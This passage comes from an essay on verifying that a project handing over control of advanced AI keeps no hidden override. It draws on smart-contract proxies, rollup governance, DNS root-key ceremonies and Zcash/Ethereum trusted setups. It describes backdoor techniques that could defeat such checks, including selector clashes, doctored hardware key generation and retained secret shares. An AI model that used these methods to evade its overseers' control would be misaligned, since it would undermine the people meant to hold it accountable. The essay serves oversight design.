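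The checker then needs to list every function that only certain callers may use. These are fairly easy to find in the source code because each one compares the caller with a stored address. For the lending fund, the list might include replacing the logic contract, pausing withdrawals and appointing a new administrator. The power to appoint is easy to underrate, but anyone who has it can regain all the others. A dishonest founder could also renounce the role labelled "owner" and leave a function that some other stored address can still call, so the checker has to rely on the comparisons rather than the labels.

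Finding out who holds each role is harder. The ledger shows which address has the role now and every address that had it before. If the address belongs to a multisig, the checker can also read how many keys it has and how many must sign. But the ledger doesn't show who has the keys. One founder could hold all nine keys of a five-of-nine multisig, or could have handed them out and kept copies. Voting contracts have a similar weakness, because whoever holds enough voting tokens has control. In February 2022, one member of Build Finance, a small collective that funded new ventures, gathered enough tokens to vote themselves into control, then sold off the collective's holdings.

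Finally, the checker has to repeat the whole procedure for each contract that the fund calls, and for the contracts that those call. A lending fund gets prices from another contract, and whoever can replace that contract could make worthless collateral look valuable, even if the fund itself has no administrator.

### Counting hidden proxies

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automatically finds proxies without their source code. It first discards every contract whose machine code lacks the instruction that lets a contract run another contract's code on its own data. It then runs each remaining contract in a simulator and calls a function with a made-up identifier. A proxy has no such function, so it forwards the call, and the tool detects where the call goes.

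They ran it on the 36 million contracts that were live at the end of October 2023 and identified 19.6 million proxies, or 54.2%. About 1.5 million of these were hidden from earlier tools because they had neither published source code nor past transactions. The total overstates how much power founders have kept, because about 89% of the proxies were cheap copies with the logic contract's address written permanently into their code, so nobody can redirect them. The remaining 2.1 million or so keep the address in data that could in principle change, and only 51,925 proxies had ever switched to new logic.

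Other counts need similar care. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) reports that about 70% of the contracts first flagged as upgradeable proxies were false alarms. Some contracts do contain deliberate backdoors. *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) classified 47 of 255 errors in token contracts as backdoors for the owner.

The simulator tests contracts with a made-up function identifier, so it misses proxies that forward only the functions their owner has registered. The discussion of triggers described a similar problem. Chen and colleagues think they missed only a few hundred of these proxies, but a founder who knew about the tool could choose that design to evade it.

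A checker who reads a proxy and its logic contract separately can still be misled. Ethereum identifies a function by the first four bytes of a hash of its name, and if a function in each contract has the same four bytes, the proxy's runs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the logic contract has a function called free_ether_withdrawal(), which pays the caller. The proxy has a function with a meaningless name, impl_LUsXCWD2AKCc(), whose hash starts with the same four bytes. Someone who tries to collect the money runs the proxy's function instead, which takes money from them. Finding a matching name took about 600 million attempts, or an hour and a half on a laptop. The tool found almost 1.6 million proxies with clashes like this, but nearly all were copies of a single contract and probably came from ordinary reuse of code.

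### How L2BEAT grades the powers that remain

Because Ethereum is slow and expensive, a lot of activity has moved to secondary networks, known as layer 2s. The most common kind, the rollup, processes transactions elsewhere and posts a compressed record of them to Ethereum, where a contract holds the users' deposits. The contract pays only withdrawals that match this record, which is protected by either a mathematical proof or a period for objections. If a team can replace the contract at will, these safeguards don't protect the deposits, because the new version could pay them to the team.

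L2BEAT, a website that tracks rollups, grades them by how much control people still have over them. In L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), Stage 0 means that a few entities have full control. At Stage 1, bugs aside, someone would have to compromise at least 75% of the security council to push through a false withdrawal or block a genuine one indefinitely. Anyone else who can upgrade the contracts has to give users at least seven days to leave. At Stage 2, users get at least 30 days, and the council may step in only for errors that the contracts can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

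An upgrade delay may not apply to everyone who can upgrade the contract. For one rollup, L2BEAT lists a ten-day window for users to leave before a regular upgrade, but warns that the security council can upgrade with no delay.

A lot of money depends on these arrangements. L2BEAT put the value held in rollups at $33.95 billion on 13 July 2026, including $17.39 billion in Arbitrum One and $11.36 billion in Base. Seidl (2026), in *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?*, writes that only a handful of networks are at Stage 1 and very few at Stage 2, the upper grades. Seidl's data company, growthepie, has had grants from Optimism, which runs one of the networks. *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization*, a BlockEden.xyz forum post, gives a second-hand count of two networks at Stage 2 in early 2026.

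*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) used a July 2025 snapshot of L2BEAT's data on 129 projects. Of these, 111 (86%) allowed instant upgrades, which give users no time to leave. In 65, withdrawals would freeze if a few approved operators stopped working. Most of the 32 incidents the paper collected from 2022 to 2025 were outages, and few matched the upgrade risk. The paper still gives that risk high priority because users could lose so much from a single malicious upgrade. A clean record would be even weaker evidence for a handover mechanism, since the controlling project would need its override only once.

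### Retained powers in use

In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million in cryptocurrency from Wormhole, a service that connects blockchains, and later put part of it into accounts managed through another service, Oasis. The company behind Oasis had kept a multisig with power over its contracts. A year after the theft, the High Court of England and Wales ordered the company to help recover the assets, and it used the multisig to have them moved to a court-authorised third party. The company said it had kept this access only to protect users in an attack and hadn't known that the design made such a recovery possible. The case suggests that even an honest builder's list of declared overrides can be incomplete.

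Thieves have also taken over such powers. Audius, a cryptocurrency project, had a setup function that made its caller the owner and was meant to run only once. The logic contract recorded that setup was complete in the same place where the proxy stored the owner's address, so each new owner's address overwrote the record and anyone could run the setup again. According to Chen and colleagues, attackers used this flaw to make themselves owners and steal tokens worth more than a million dollars.

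Giving up the powers is also risky. In November 2017 a user accidentally took ownership of a contract shared by hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity, and then destroyed the contract. The wallets depended on it and had no way to switch to a replacement, so about 514,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) has been stuck in them since. Seidl defends security councils on similar grounds, arguing that the proof systems behind rollups are extremely complex, that a bug could lose all the deposits, and that a team is being careful if it keeps a council until the software has proved reliable.

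L2BEAT accepts this and says that removing the council makes users safer only once its members are a bigger risk than bugs in the software. It refers to a calculation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In a simplified version, any six members of a council of eight can override the software, and each member has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that six or more are corrupt is about 0.002%, and the chance that too few honest members are left to repair a bug is about 3.8%. If the software has a 1% chance of a fatal bug, the total risk is 1% without the council and about 0.04% with it. Removing the council is safer only if the chance of a fatal bug is below about one in 40,000.

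The result depends heavily on the council members being independent. If there were a 1% chance that the founders had secretly filled six seats with their own people, the council would add about as much risk as the bug. A verifier who suspects the builder would probably want to know who chose the members before asking how many of them have to sign.

### The override that was in no contract

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It launched in April 2016 and collected 11.5 million ether from more than 18,000 investors. When a member withdrew money, the contract sent the payment first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. If the recipient was also a contract, the payment ran that contract's code. In June 2016 a thief used a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal, and since the balance hadn't changed yet, the fund kept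 paying. The thief took about $50 million worth of ether.

The fund had no function for getting the money back, but its rules stopped the thief from withdrawing it for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software with a one-off exception, which moved the fund's ether into a contract where investors could collect refunds. Most of the people running the network adopted it that July. A minority kept using the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

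The people who ran the computers underneath the fund had the power to reverse a theft, but a checker who examined the fund role by role that May could have concluded that nobody did. Using that power took weeks of public argument and the agreement of many independent operators, and it split the network in two, so it was hardly a secret override. But if one company had run all the computers, it could have made the same change overnight without telling anyone, and a controlling project usually does run all its own computers.

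### A checklist for the programs but not for the model

Some parts of a handover mechanism are ordinary programs, and a verifier could check them in much the same way as the lending fund. In the example with the nine-member board, the project could publish the code that checks licences and signatures, list every key that can change it, and put a delay on every change. Anyone can see from Ethereum's ledger which program is running, but a private data centre has no such public record, so the verifier would also need evidence from the servers, such as a public log of their updates.

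The delay is useful only if someone can act during it. Users of a rollup can withdraw their money, but other governments have no equivalent exit if one project has the most capable AI. The board does control the chip licences, so if each licence lasts a month and every change takes 40 days, it could read a proposed change, stop signing, and have the chips shut down before the change took effect.

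This method doesn't extend to the enforcement model. Someone checking a smart contract can list the powers it grants because each one depends on a visible line of code that compares the caller's address with a stored address. A trained model has no such lines of code. A verifier can list the people who can replace the model's weights, but nobody can yet use the weights to list the people it would obey.

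## The signing ceremonies for the internet's root key

In the invented example, the board's control of the AI systems depends on nobody having copied the signing key before the nine members received their shares. Since 2010, the people who run the internet's domain name system have addressed a similar doubt with key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed procedures for creating, using or destroying a cryptographic key. They publish most of the record.

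The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its root key signs a short list of working keys. Those keys sign the root zone, the directory at the top of the system that lists where to find .org, .com and every other ending. A computer that has the public half of the root key can follow the signatures down to a website's address and reject a forged address.

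ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate PTI keeps the key and publishes its documents under the name IANA. The American company Verisign holds the working keys.

### From the safe to the signature

The private half of the root key is stored in several hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it. IANA keeps its HSMs at two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and normally holds four ceremonies a year.

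IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides each facility into seven tiers. The first three lead to the ceremony room, which is the only way into a cage containing two safes. One safe holds the HSMs, and the other holds safe deposit boxes with the smartcards that activate the HSMs. Nobody may know both safe combinations or be alone in the ceremony room or the cage.

Each facility has seven crypto officers, who come from the technical internet community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each officer has a metal key to one deposit box, which opens only if the ceremony administrator, who is a staff member, also turns a guard key. In *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2017) wrote that his duties as an officer at Culpeper included helping to open his box, and called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful". A signing ceremony needs at least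 nine people: the administrator, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of the two safes, a system administrator and three crypto officers. External witnesses, who can include auditors, watch under escort.

A month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter. IANA's staff write a script covering every step, and observers can read a draft in advance. The ceremony then runs roughly as follows:

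1. The controllers open the safes. Staff bring out an HSM and the officers' cards, all in tamper-evident bags with serial numbers that people can compare with the log.
2. Three officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. The PIN is 11223344 for every card and IANA publishes it, so the protection lies in who can reach the cards.
3. Staff load Verisign's file. A Verisign representative reads out its hash, in the room or over a loudspeaker, or the software checks that the file follows from the previous quarter's.
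4. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot of the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so neighbouring slots overlap.
5. Staff copy out the signatures, deactivate the HSM, seal everything in signed bags and return it to the safes.

IANA broadcasts the ceremony live. People can apply to attend at least 45 days ahead and pay their own travel costs, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. The files posted with IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, from February 2025, include the proposed and annotated scripts, footage from three audit cameras, the signing logs, the HSM's own log, and the signing computer's complete operating system with its hash. An outside firm audits the operation every year. IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception, for the period ending in November 2025.

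### Three of seven and five of seven

Two rules limit who can use the root key. First, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), nobody may activate an HSM without three of the seven unaffiliated crypto officers. Second, IANA divides the key that protects the root key's backups among seven other outsiders, the recovery key share holders, any five of whom can restore that key. An HSM releases the root key in encrypted form so that staff can keep two of these backups at each facility. The share holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and prove once a year that they still have them.

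Dividing a key in this way is called secret sharing. The five-of-nine curve described earlier is hard to follow by hand, but a two-of-three split needs only a straight line. Let the arithmetic wrap around at 11, and suppose the secret is 7. The dealer, who makes the shares, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The three holders receive the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5 after wrapping around. The secret is the value at 0.

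Holders 1 and 3 can recover it together. The line goes from 10 at holder 1 to 5 at holder 3, a change of −5, which wraps around to 6. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from holder 1's value gives 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that gives a first share of 10. For example, a secret of 4 with a slope of 6 would also give 10.

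The dealer knows the secret and could also hand out bad shares. If holder 3 had received a 6 instead of a 5, holders 1 and 3 would have calculated the secret as 1, with no sign of an error. To check for bad shares, IANA's procedure has staff rebuild the backup key from its shares in other HSMs before anyone relies on it. Rebuilding the key this way cannot show that the dealer, here an HSM, erased the secret.

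The two rules are also enforced differently. Mathematics guarantees that four of the recovery shares reveal nothing, no matter who built the equipment that later combines them. The three-officer rule is a setting on a device that already contains the whole root key, so it holds only if the HSM works as its maker claims and nobody has changed the setting. A board that receives nine smartcards for an HSM should ask whether mathematics or a device setting enforces its threshold.

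### Four keys since 2010

The root has had two key changes, known as rollovers, and one false start. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the status of each key.

| Key | Generated | Signed the root zone's keys | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | Revoked January 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | October 2016 | October 2018 to 11 October 2026 | Revocation due 11 January 2027 |
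| KSK-2023 | April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | Active |

Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that IANA gave up the 2023 key because its hardware security modules (HSMs) had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, and the key would have outlived the supported life of the devices protecting it. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) set out a plan to replace the Keyper devices with Luna HSMs from another vendor, Thales. Staff generated KSK-2024 in the new devices at Culpeper on 26 April 2024 and copied it to El Segundo that July.

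They then waited more than two years to use the new key, because computers all over the world had to learn it first. On 15 October 2026, four days after the changeover, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry. IANA can still reverse the changeover until the old key is revoked in January 2027. This override is declared and has a published end date, and staff had already signed a set of keys for backing out at the February 2025 ceremony.

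Old keys can remain trusted after they are revoked, which is a problem for anyone designing a handover. Wessels and Arends write that about 3.5% of the name-lookup servers that report their trusted keys still listed KSK-2010 seven years after its revocation. If chips or enforcement models did the same, someone with a secret copy of the old key could still command a few of them long after the board believed the key no longer worked.

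### Departures from the script

Small departures from the ceremony script are common. *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), a crypto officer's post for the Latin American address registry LACNIC, reports that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without one since the officer took the role two years earlier. The audits for those years reported no exceptions, but IANA's procedure allows departures. The administrator, who works for the operator, consults the internal witness and decides what to do, and staff document the event and handle it as an incident. A clean audit therefore doesn't mean that every ceremony followed the script.

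The pandemic forced IANA to sign much further ahead. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that staff signed keys for three quarters at once on 23 April 2020 and did the same in February 2021, so two ceremonies covered eighteen months. IANA had changed its policy to allow extra signatures to be made in advance 16 days before the April ceremony. It added rules for storing them and for management approval in November 2020, after the first batch had been made. Under the current policy, the operator holds back each extra signature until it is within 180 days of expiring.

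This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but it also let the root run for nine months without any crypto officer's help. If the board in the invented example signed nine months of chip licences in advance because travel was difficult, it would lose its power to stop the chips during that time, even if the storage rules were good.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers cases where the officers cannot attend at all. Staff first look for another date before the current signatures expire. If there is time, officers can send their deposit-box keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. Otherwise, staff drill the boxes open, film themselves doing it, and prepare signed statements of what they did. If neither facility is usable, they generate a temporary key in an HSM somewhere else and publish it for the world to adopt.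 Once officers can travel again, IANA holds an extraordinary ceremony to restore the normal arrangements.

### If the operator were dishonest

IANA's record gives no reason to suspect it of misusing the key. But a controlling project would deserve less trust, so we should ask what the same procedure would achieve if the operator wanted to cheat.

Witnesses can confirm who was in the room, which cards went into the HSM, and that the bag numbers matched the log. When staff generate a new key, they announce its hash, so anyone present can later confirm that the public key on the internet is the one from the ceremony. People who weren't there can check the signatures mathematically. The root key's signature method allows only one valid signature for each message, so the HSM can't hide information in a valid signature.

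Outsiders see much less between ceremonies. Everything needed to activate an HSM, including the cards, stays in the facility, and the PIN is public. The administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers could reach the deposit boxes under the ordinary access rules and then drill them open. They could then sign anything without a crypto officer taking part.

Anyone who forced open an officer's safe deposit box would leave traces, such as a damaged lock, a torn bag, log entries and camera footage. But the operator runs the cameras and the access system, so the best independent evidence might come from an officer who finds that their key no longer fits or that a bag has the wrong number. The three-officer rule therefore serves partly to detect break-ins, but detection can be slow. Ceremonies usually alternate between the two sites, so an officer might not see the box for six months.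 False signatures might also go unnoticed, since an attacker could show them only to chosen victims and leave the public root zone unchanged.

No witness can see inside the HSM. To make a root key, the device should pick two very large prime numbers at random, keep them secret and publish their product. A doctored device could instead calculate the primes from its serial number and a second number known only to its maker. The product would look like any other and every signature would verify, but the maker could work out the private key without access to the device. A device could also appear to generate a key but install one that someone had prepared in advance. In either case, the hash that staff read out would be correct, and the log would look normal because the HSM writes it.

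IANA checks that a new HSM is the one its maker shipped by comparing its serial and bag numbers with those the maker sends separately. This protects against someone swapping the device in transit, but not against the maker or an operator colluding with the maker. IANA also requires HSMs that have passed, or are going through, a US government certification scheme. Certification is useful but has missed serious faults. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and elsewhere showed that certified chips from Infineon had for years been generating keys that outsiders could break. That flaw was accidental, and a deliberate one would probably be better hidden.

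### Making the gaps smaller

IANA publishes the signing computer's operating system, but the published files for the February 2025 ceremony don't include the HSM's internal software. If an HSM maker published its circuit designs and code, outsiders could look for a doctored key generator and rebuild the code to compare hashes. They would still need to physically inspect the chip in the room to show that it matches the published design.

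Using several vendors at once would spread the risk. If HSMs from three makers each contribute a random number and the key depends on the sum, two dishonest makers who know their own numbers still can't predict the key. IANA's move from Keyper to Luna doesn't give this protection, because one vendor's devices generated each key. Adding the numbers also creates a new weak point, because the device that does it would hold the whole key. Keeping the parts separate and never assembling the whole key avoids this problem.

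Public randomness, such as lottery numbers drawn on the day, prevents a device from producing a key that its maker prepared in advance, provided that the device uses the numbers. It adds no secrecy, because the maker can read the lottery results too. Private randomness from the officers would add some secrecy. Fifty rolls of an ordinary die have about 8 × 10³⁸ possible outcomes. If each officer rolled out of sight and typed in the results, a maker who knew everything else about the device would still have to guess the rolls. The maker also could not have prepared the key before the ceremony.

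The verifiers could choose the device at random. Suppose they buy 20 HSMs, draw lots for the one to use, and take the other 19 apart. If the maker doctored one device, there is a 5% chance that they draw it, and if the maker doctored two or more, they will dismantle at least one. The same method can test whether a device uses the officers' dice. The device generates 20 keys, the officers draw one to keep, and for the other 19 they reveal every input and recalculate the key on an independent computer. A device that ignored the dice once would escape detection one time in 20. These odds hold only if inspectors would recognise a doctored device when they opened it, and the recalculation won't reveal a hidden transmitter.

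Even with all these measures, three officers could collude with the staff, or the operator could quietly influence who becomes an officer, since its staff maintain the list. The measures also don't cover a key that the controlling project made before the verifiers arrived, and the board's best response to such a key is to replace it.

Many name-lookup servers accept a new root key automatically once they have seen it for 30 days with the current key's signature on it. That works well if the current key is safe, but anyone who had kept a copy could use it to introduce a key of their own to any machine whose traffic they controlled for a month. Revoking the old key afterwards would not remove the key they had added. A board that inherited a suspect key would do better to have inspectors watch its new public key being installed directly in each chip and each copy of the enforcement model's software,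 without relying on the old key's signature.

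## Setups in which nobody holds the whole secret: Zcash and Ethereum

Wiping the disk in front of witnesses and melting the computer doesn't prove that a controlling project has deleted a secret number it generated, because someone may have copied the number first. Wang and colleagues mention that quantum computing could in theory allow a proof of deletion in special settings, but for ordinary data it is generally impossible. The alternative is to have several people each contribute a part of the number, so that no one ever has the whole. The result is safe if at least one of them destroys their part.

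Cryptocurrency projects have the most experience with this method because many of them use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, uses them to show that a hidden payment spends real coins. The most efficient proof systems need public constants calculated from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. Once the constants exist, the number has no legitimate use, so everyone who contributed a part of it can destroy that part, whereas IANA has to keep the internet's root key to sign with it.

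### A chain of contributions

The arithmetic modulo 23 from the Pedersen example is enough to show how this works. The starting value is g = 2, and exponents wrap around at 11. Three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, contribute in turn:

1. Ana picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8.
2. Ben picks 5 and publishes 8⁵ = 16 (mod 23).
3. Carla picks 4 and publishes 16⁴ = 9 (mod 23).

The final value is 2 raised to the power 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which wraps around to 5, the combined secret. 2⁵ is 9 modulo 23, but nobody had to calculate the 5 to reach the 9. If Ana and Ben pool their numbers, they still need Carla's. To find it, they would have to work out which power of 16 gives 9. Here they would succeed on the fourth attempt, but real groups are far too large to search. The group in Ethereum's ceremony has more than 10⁷⁶ elements.

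This protection is weaker in one respect than splitting a key along a curve, where no amount of computing helps someone with too few shares. Only one exponent fits the 9 that Carla published, and a large enough quantum computer could find that exponent even in a group used in practice. That would matter for a mechanism meant to last for decades.

In practice, the contributors publish a long list of powers whose exponents are the secret, its square, its cube and so on. With a combined secret of 5, the second entry would be 2²⁵, which is 8 modulo 23. Each contributor updates the whole list, raising the first entry to the power of their own number, the second to the square of that number, and so on.

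A dishonest contributor might try to discard the earlier contributions. Suppose Ben ignored Ana's 8 and published 2⁶ = 18 (mod 23), so that he alone knew the secret so far. The rules require him to prove that he knows an exponent that takes her 8 to his 18. That exponent is 2, because 8² is also 18 (mod 23), but in a group as large as those used in practice, he could find it only if he knew Ana's 3.

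An honest Ben has to prove that he knows the 5 without revealing it. A classic method, devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, works like this:

1. Ben picks a throwaway number, 7, and publishes 8⁷ = 12 (mod 23).
2. He receives an unpredictable challenge, say 2.
3. He answers with 7 + 2 × 5 = 17, which wraps around to 6.

Anyone can now check that 8⁶ and 12 × 16² both come to 13. The throwaway 7 hides the 5, and a cheat who didn't know the 5 could prepare a correct answer to only one possible challenge. Real ceremonies use various proofs of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, each contributor must show that they know their number, that the list still consists of successive powers of one secret, and that their number isn't 0. Raising everything to the power 0 would turn the list into 1s and erase all earlier contributions.

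These proofs show that Ben built on Ana's result with a number he knew. They can't show that he destroyed the number afterwards.

### Six participants and one disc

Zcash held its first ceremony over a weekend in October 2016. The six participants included people from the founding team and from academia. Also among them were Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who openly criticized the project, and the whistleblower Edward Snowden, who used a pseudonym. Each participant did the calculations on a computer that never went online and used DVDs to carry data between it and a second, networked computer.

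The participants also had to commit to their numbers before the calculation began. Otherwise, the last participant could have tried many numbers and kept the one whose result suited them best. But committing in advance meant that the organisers had to choose all six participants beforehand, and any one participant could have stopped the ceremony by dropping out.

Peter Todd wrote a long account of the precautions he took. He bought a laptop from a shop with cash and removed its wireless adapter and drives before switching it on. He then ran the calculations in a foil-lined box in a rented car while driving around British Columbia, so that an eavesdropper would have had to follow him. Afterwards he blackened the laptop's electronics with a propane torch. He had argued that only some participants should destroy their computers and that others should keep theirs for forensic examination, because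 destroying a computer also destroys any evidence of tampering.

None of this dealt with his main objection. All six offline computers ran the same software, and he knew of no independent audit of the process that had produced it. If the program had chosen predictable numbers or hidden the secrets in its output, honest participants would have leaked all six parts without knowing it. Until someone audited the software, he wrote, the ceremony was "a bunch of crypto hocus pocus that means nothing". He later took the account down, pending answers to his questions about the builds, and said he didn't think the setup should be called a multi-party computation.

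As with Ethereum's security councils, having many participants makes a setup safer only to the extent that they are independent. If each of six participants independently had a one in ten chance of being compromised, the chance that all six were compromised would be one in a million. A 1% chance that their shared software was corrupt would raise that to about 1%.

One reply to Todd, made by Wang and colleagues, is that the ceremony's code was public and that the security firm NCC Group audited it. This helps, but an audit doesn't show that the discs were built from that code. Showing that would take a reproducible build. The auditor was also connected to the ceremony, since Electric Coin Company (2019), the company behind Zcash, lists an NCC Group employee among the participants. Another reply is that the computers started from write-once DVDs, which investigators could examine later. Todd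 himself relied on this, although he wondered whether someone could alter a DVD after writing it. The most convincing reply is that participants in later ceremonies could write their own software.

### Ethereum's 141,416 contributions

In 2023 Ethereum needed a similar list of constants for KZG, a new kind of commitment that lets a short value stand for a large batch of data. The aim was to reduce what rollups pay to post their records. Anyone who knew the secret could open such a commitment to data that wasn't in the batch.

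By then, Zcash's cryptographers had designed a ceremony that people could join and leave as they liked, and Zcash had used it for its own second setup in 2018. In Ethereum's version, anyone with a GitHub account or a previously used Ethereum address could contribute from a web browser in under a minute, once their turn came. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, explained in *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2022) that the setup could be broken only if every participant colluded or every version of the software had a bug. The foundation encouraged people to write their own versions and offered funding. Participants could eventually choose from ten programs, written by different people in several programming languages.

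The ceremony ran for 208 days and collected 141,416 contributions. A coordinating server chose the next contributor at random and checked each result. The foundation published the full transcript with its hash, so contributors could confirm that the final result included their contribution.

Before the ceremony began, the foundation hired the security firm Sigma Prime to examine the server's software and the web page. *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) lists 15 issues, one of them critical. The critical one was that the server ignored errors when it read badly formed entries, so a contributor could have submitted a disguised zero that the check for zeros missed, which would have wiped out every contribution before and after it. The developers fixed this, and Sigma Prime found no new issues when it tested the repairs. The two cryptographic libraries that the server could use still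 treated some zero values differently, a minor issue that the report left open.

For two weeks in April 2023, the foundation also accepted 14 special contributions that needed more time or equipment. One team computed its part on a satellite, another took its random numbers from the seismic shock of an explosion, and a third used a dice tower during a board game. Several destroyed their storage media afterwards. These efforts protect against a fault in the usual source of random numbers, and a well-documented event with many people is harder to fake than a contribution made in a browser. But according to the foundation's list, 12 of the 14 ran the same program, so Todd's objection still applies to most of them. The two teams that wrote their own software probably added more assurance than another unusual source of randomness would have.

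The count of 141,416 contributions is a poor measure of how many independent people took part. The Ethereum Foundation found clear signs that many came from linked addresses controlled by a single person or group. It had required addresses to have a history of past transactions, at times as many as 128, but this only slowed these contributors down. The duplicates did no harm, because an extra contribution can't undo an honest one, but they added no protection against the people who made them. Thousands of separate participants also relied on the same code because they used the same web page.

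A controlling project could easily produce many contributions by itself, so rather than count them, a verifier would do better to find one contributor it has good reason to trust. It could also be that contributor itself. A rival government that writes its own program, runs it on its own computer and destroys its own number doesn't need to trust any other participant to keep a secret. Those who didn't take part still have to decide whom to believe.

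### Honest participants and a faulty design

Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that on 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, noticed a small mathematical mistake in the design that the six participants had followed in 2016. The mistake would have let an attacker create unlimited Zcash even if all six had destroyed their secrets.

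The design came from a 2014 research paper. A proof in this system combines published constants, and the checks work only if a cheat can't get certain other values. The paper's procedure mistakenly produced some of those values, which honest users never needed. With them, a cheat could turn a valid proof of one statement into an accepted proof of a different one, such as a payment with coins that didn't exist. The extra values weren't in the files that Zcash users downloaded, but they were in the ceremony's transcript, which the company had published so that people could check it.

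Experts had missed the mistake for years. A researcher at Microsoft examined the paper in 2015 and found a different error. The design had no complete security proof and relied on its similarity to an older system. When the Zcash company's cryptographers tried to write a proof, they missed the flaw too. The ceremony could not have exposed it, because everyone was correctly following a flawed design.

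Only four people at Electric Coin Company knew about the flaw while it was being fixed. They removed the transcript from the internet and told people it had been deleted by accident. They then hid the repair in an upgrade already planned for October 2018, which switched Zcash to a different proof system with constants from the second ceremony. The company disclosed the flaw in February 2019, eleven months after Gabizon found it.

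The company believes nobody used the flaw, but it can't be certain. Zcash hides individual payments, but anyone can see how many coins enter and leave the hidden pool. If more had left than entered, the forgery would have been obvious. A smaller forgery could have gone unnoticed as long as other people's coins stayed in the pool.

The secrecy was probably justified, since a public warning would have revealed to thieves which file to look for. But verifiers shouldn't depend on the builder's archive, because a controlling project with something to hide could offer the same excuse for a missing record, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The company could rebuild the transcript in November 2018 only because the participants still had their DVDs.

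### Skipped steps and setups without secrets

Wang and colleagues (2025) sort setups by whether they need a secret and how long people can keep contributing. A transparent setup needs no secret because its constants come from public values, as with the hashing method for Pedersen commitments. Among setups that do need a secret, some require a new ceremony for each program whose results people want to prove, while a universal setup serves every program up to a certain size. An updatable setup lets people add contributions at any time, and one secure update hides the secret permanently. This suits a verifier who arrives late and distrusts all earlier contributors, provided the system then switches to the updated constants.

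They also distinguish the protocol, which is the mathematical procedure, from the ceremony in which people carry it out. The flaw Gabizon found was in the protocol, while Todd's complaint was about the ceremony. Wang and colleagues looked at more than 40 ceremonies and proposed five standards: a ceremony should leave enough time for everyone to contribute, work without a central coordinator, be open to anyone, keep its records available and document its procedures. None of the ceremonies met all five. Some projects had lost the intermediate results or even the final ones, so nobody can check those setups today.

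In early 2026, two small cryptocurrency services, Veil (private payments) and Foom (a lottery), showed the danger of skipping part of the setup. Both used a proof system that needs a general ceremony followed by a second step for the particular program. The standard software gives two of the constants the same placeholder value, and the second step is meant to replace one of them. Neither team ran that step, so the two constants stayed equal, which let anyone forge a proof and withdraw money.

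The security firm zkSecurity describes both cases in *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*. An attacker emptied Veil of 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000, in a single transaction. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* attributes the withdrawals from Foom to two "white hats", security researchers who took the money before a thief could. zkSecurity puts the amount taken from Foom at about $1.4 million, while Rekt News' *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) puts it at $2.26 million.

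Anyone could have found this fault by comparing two numbers on a public ledger, and Foom had been offering a reward for finding bugs since June 2025. zkSecurity admits that it could have missed the same fault in a project it had audited, because clients often ask for a review of the program but not of its installation. Verifiers of a handover mechanism would need to check the constants in the installed system as well as the ceremony's design. Checking the constants would reveal a skipped step, but not whether someone had kept a copy of the secret.

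A transparent setup leaves no secret for anyone to copy, but the rest of the system can still be faulty. Zcash's newest hidden pool, Orchard, which opened in May 2022, has never relied on a secret setup. On 29 May 2026 a security researcher, Taylor Hornby, found that it too allowed unlimited counterfeiting. One of the rules for checking payments was so loose that it accepted false inputs. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026), leading cryptographers had reviewed the system without noticing the flaw. Hornby found it with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before.

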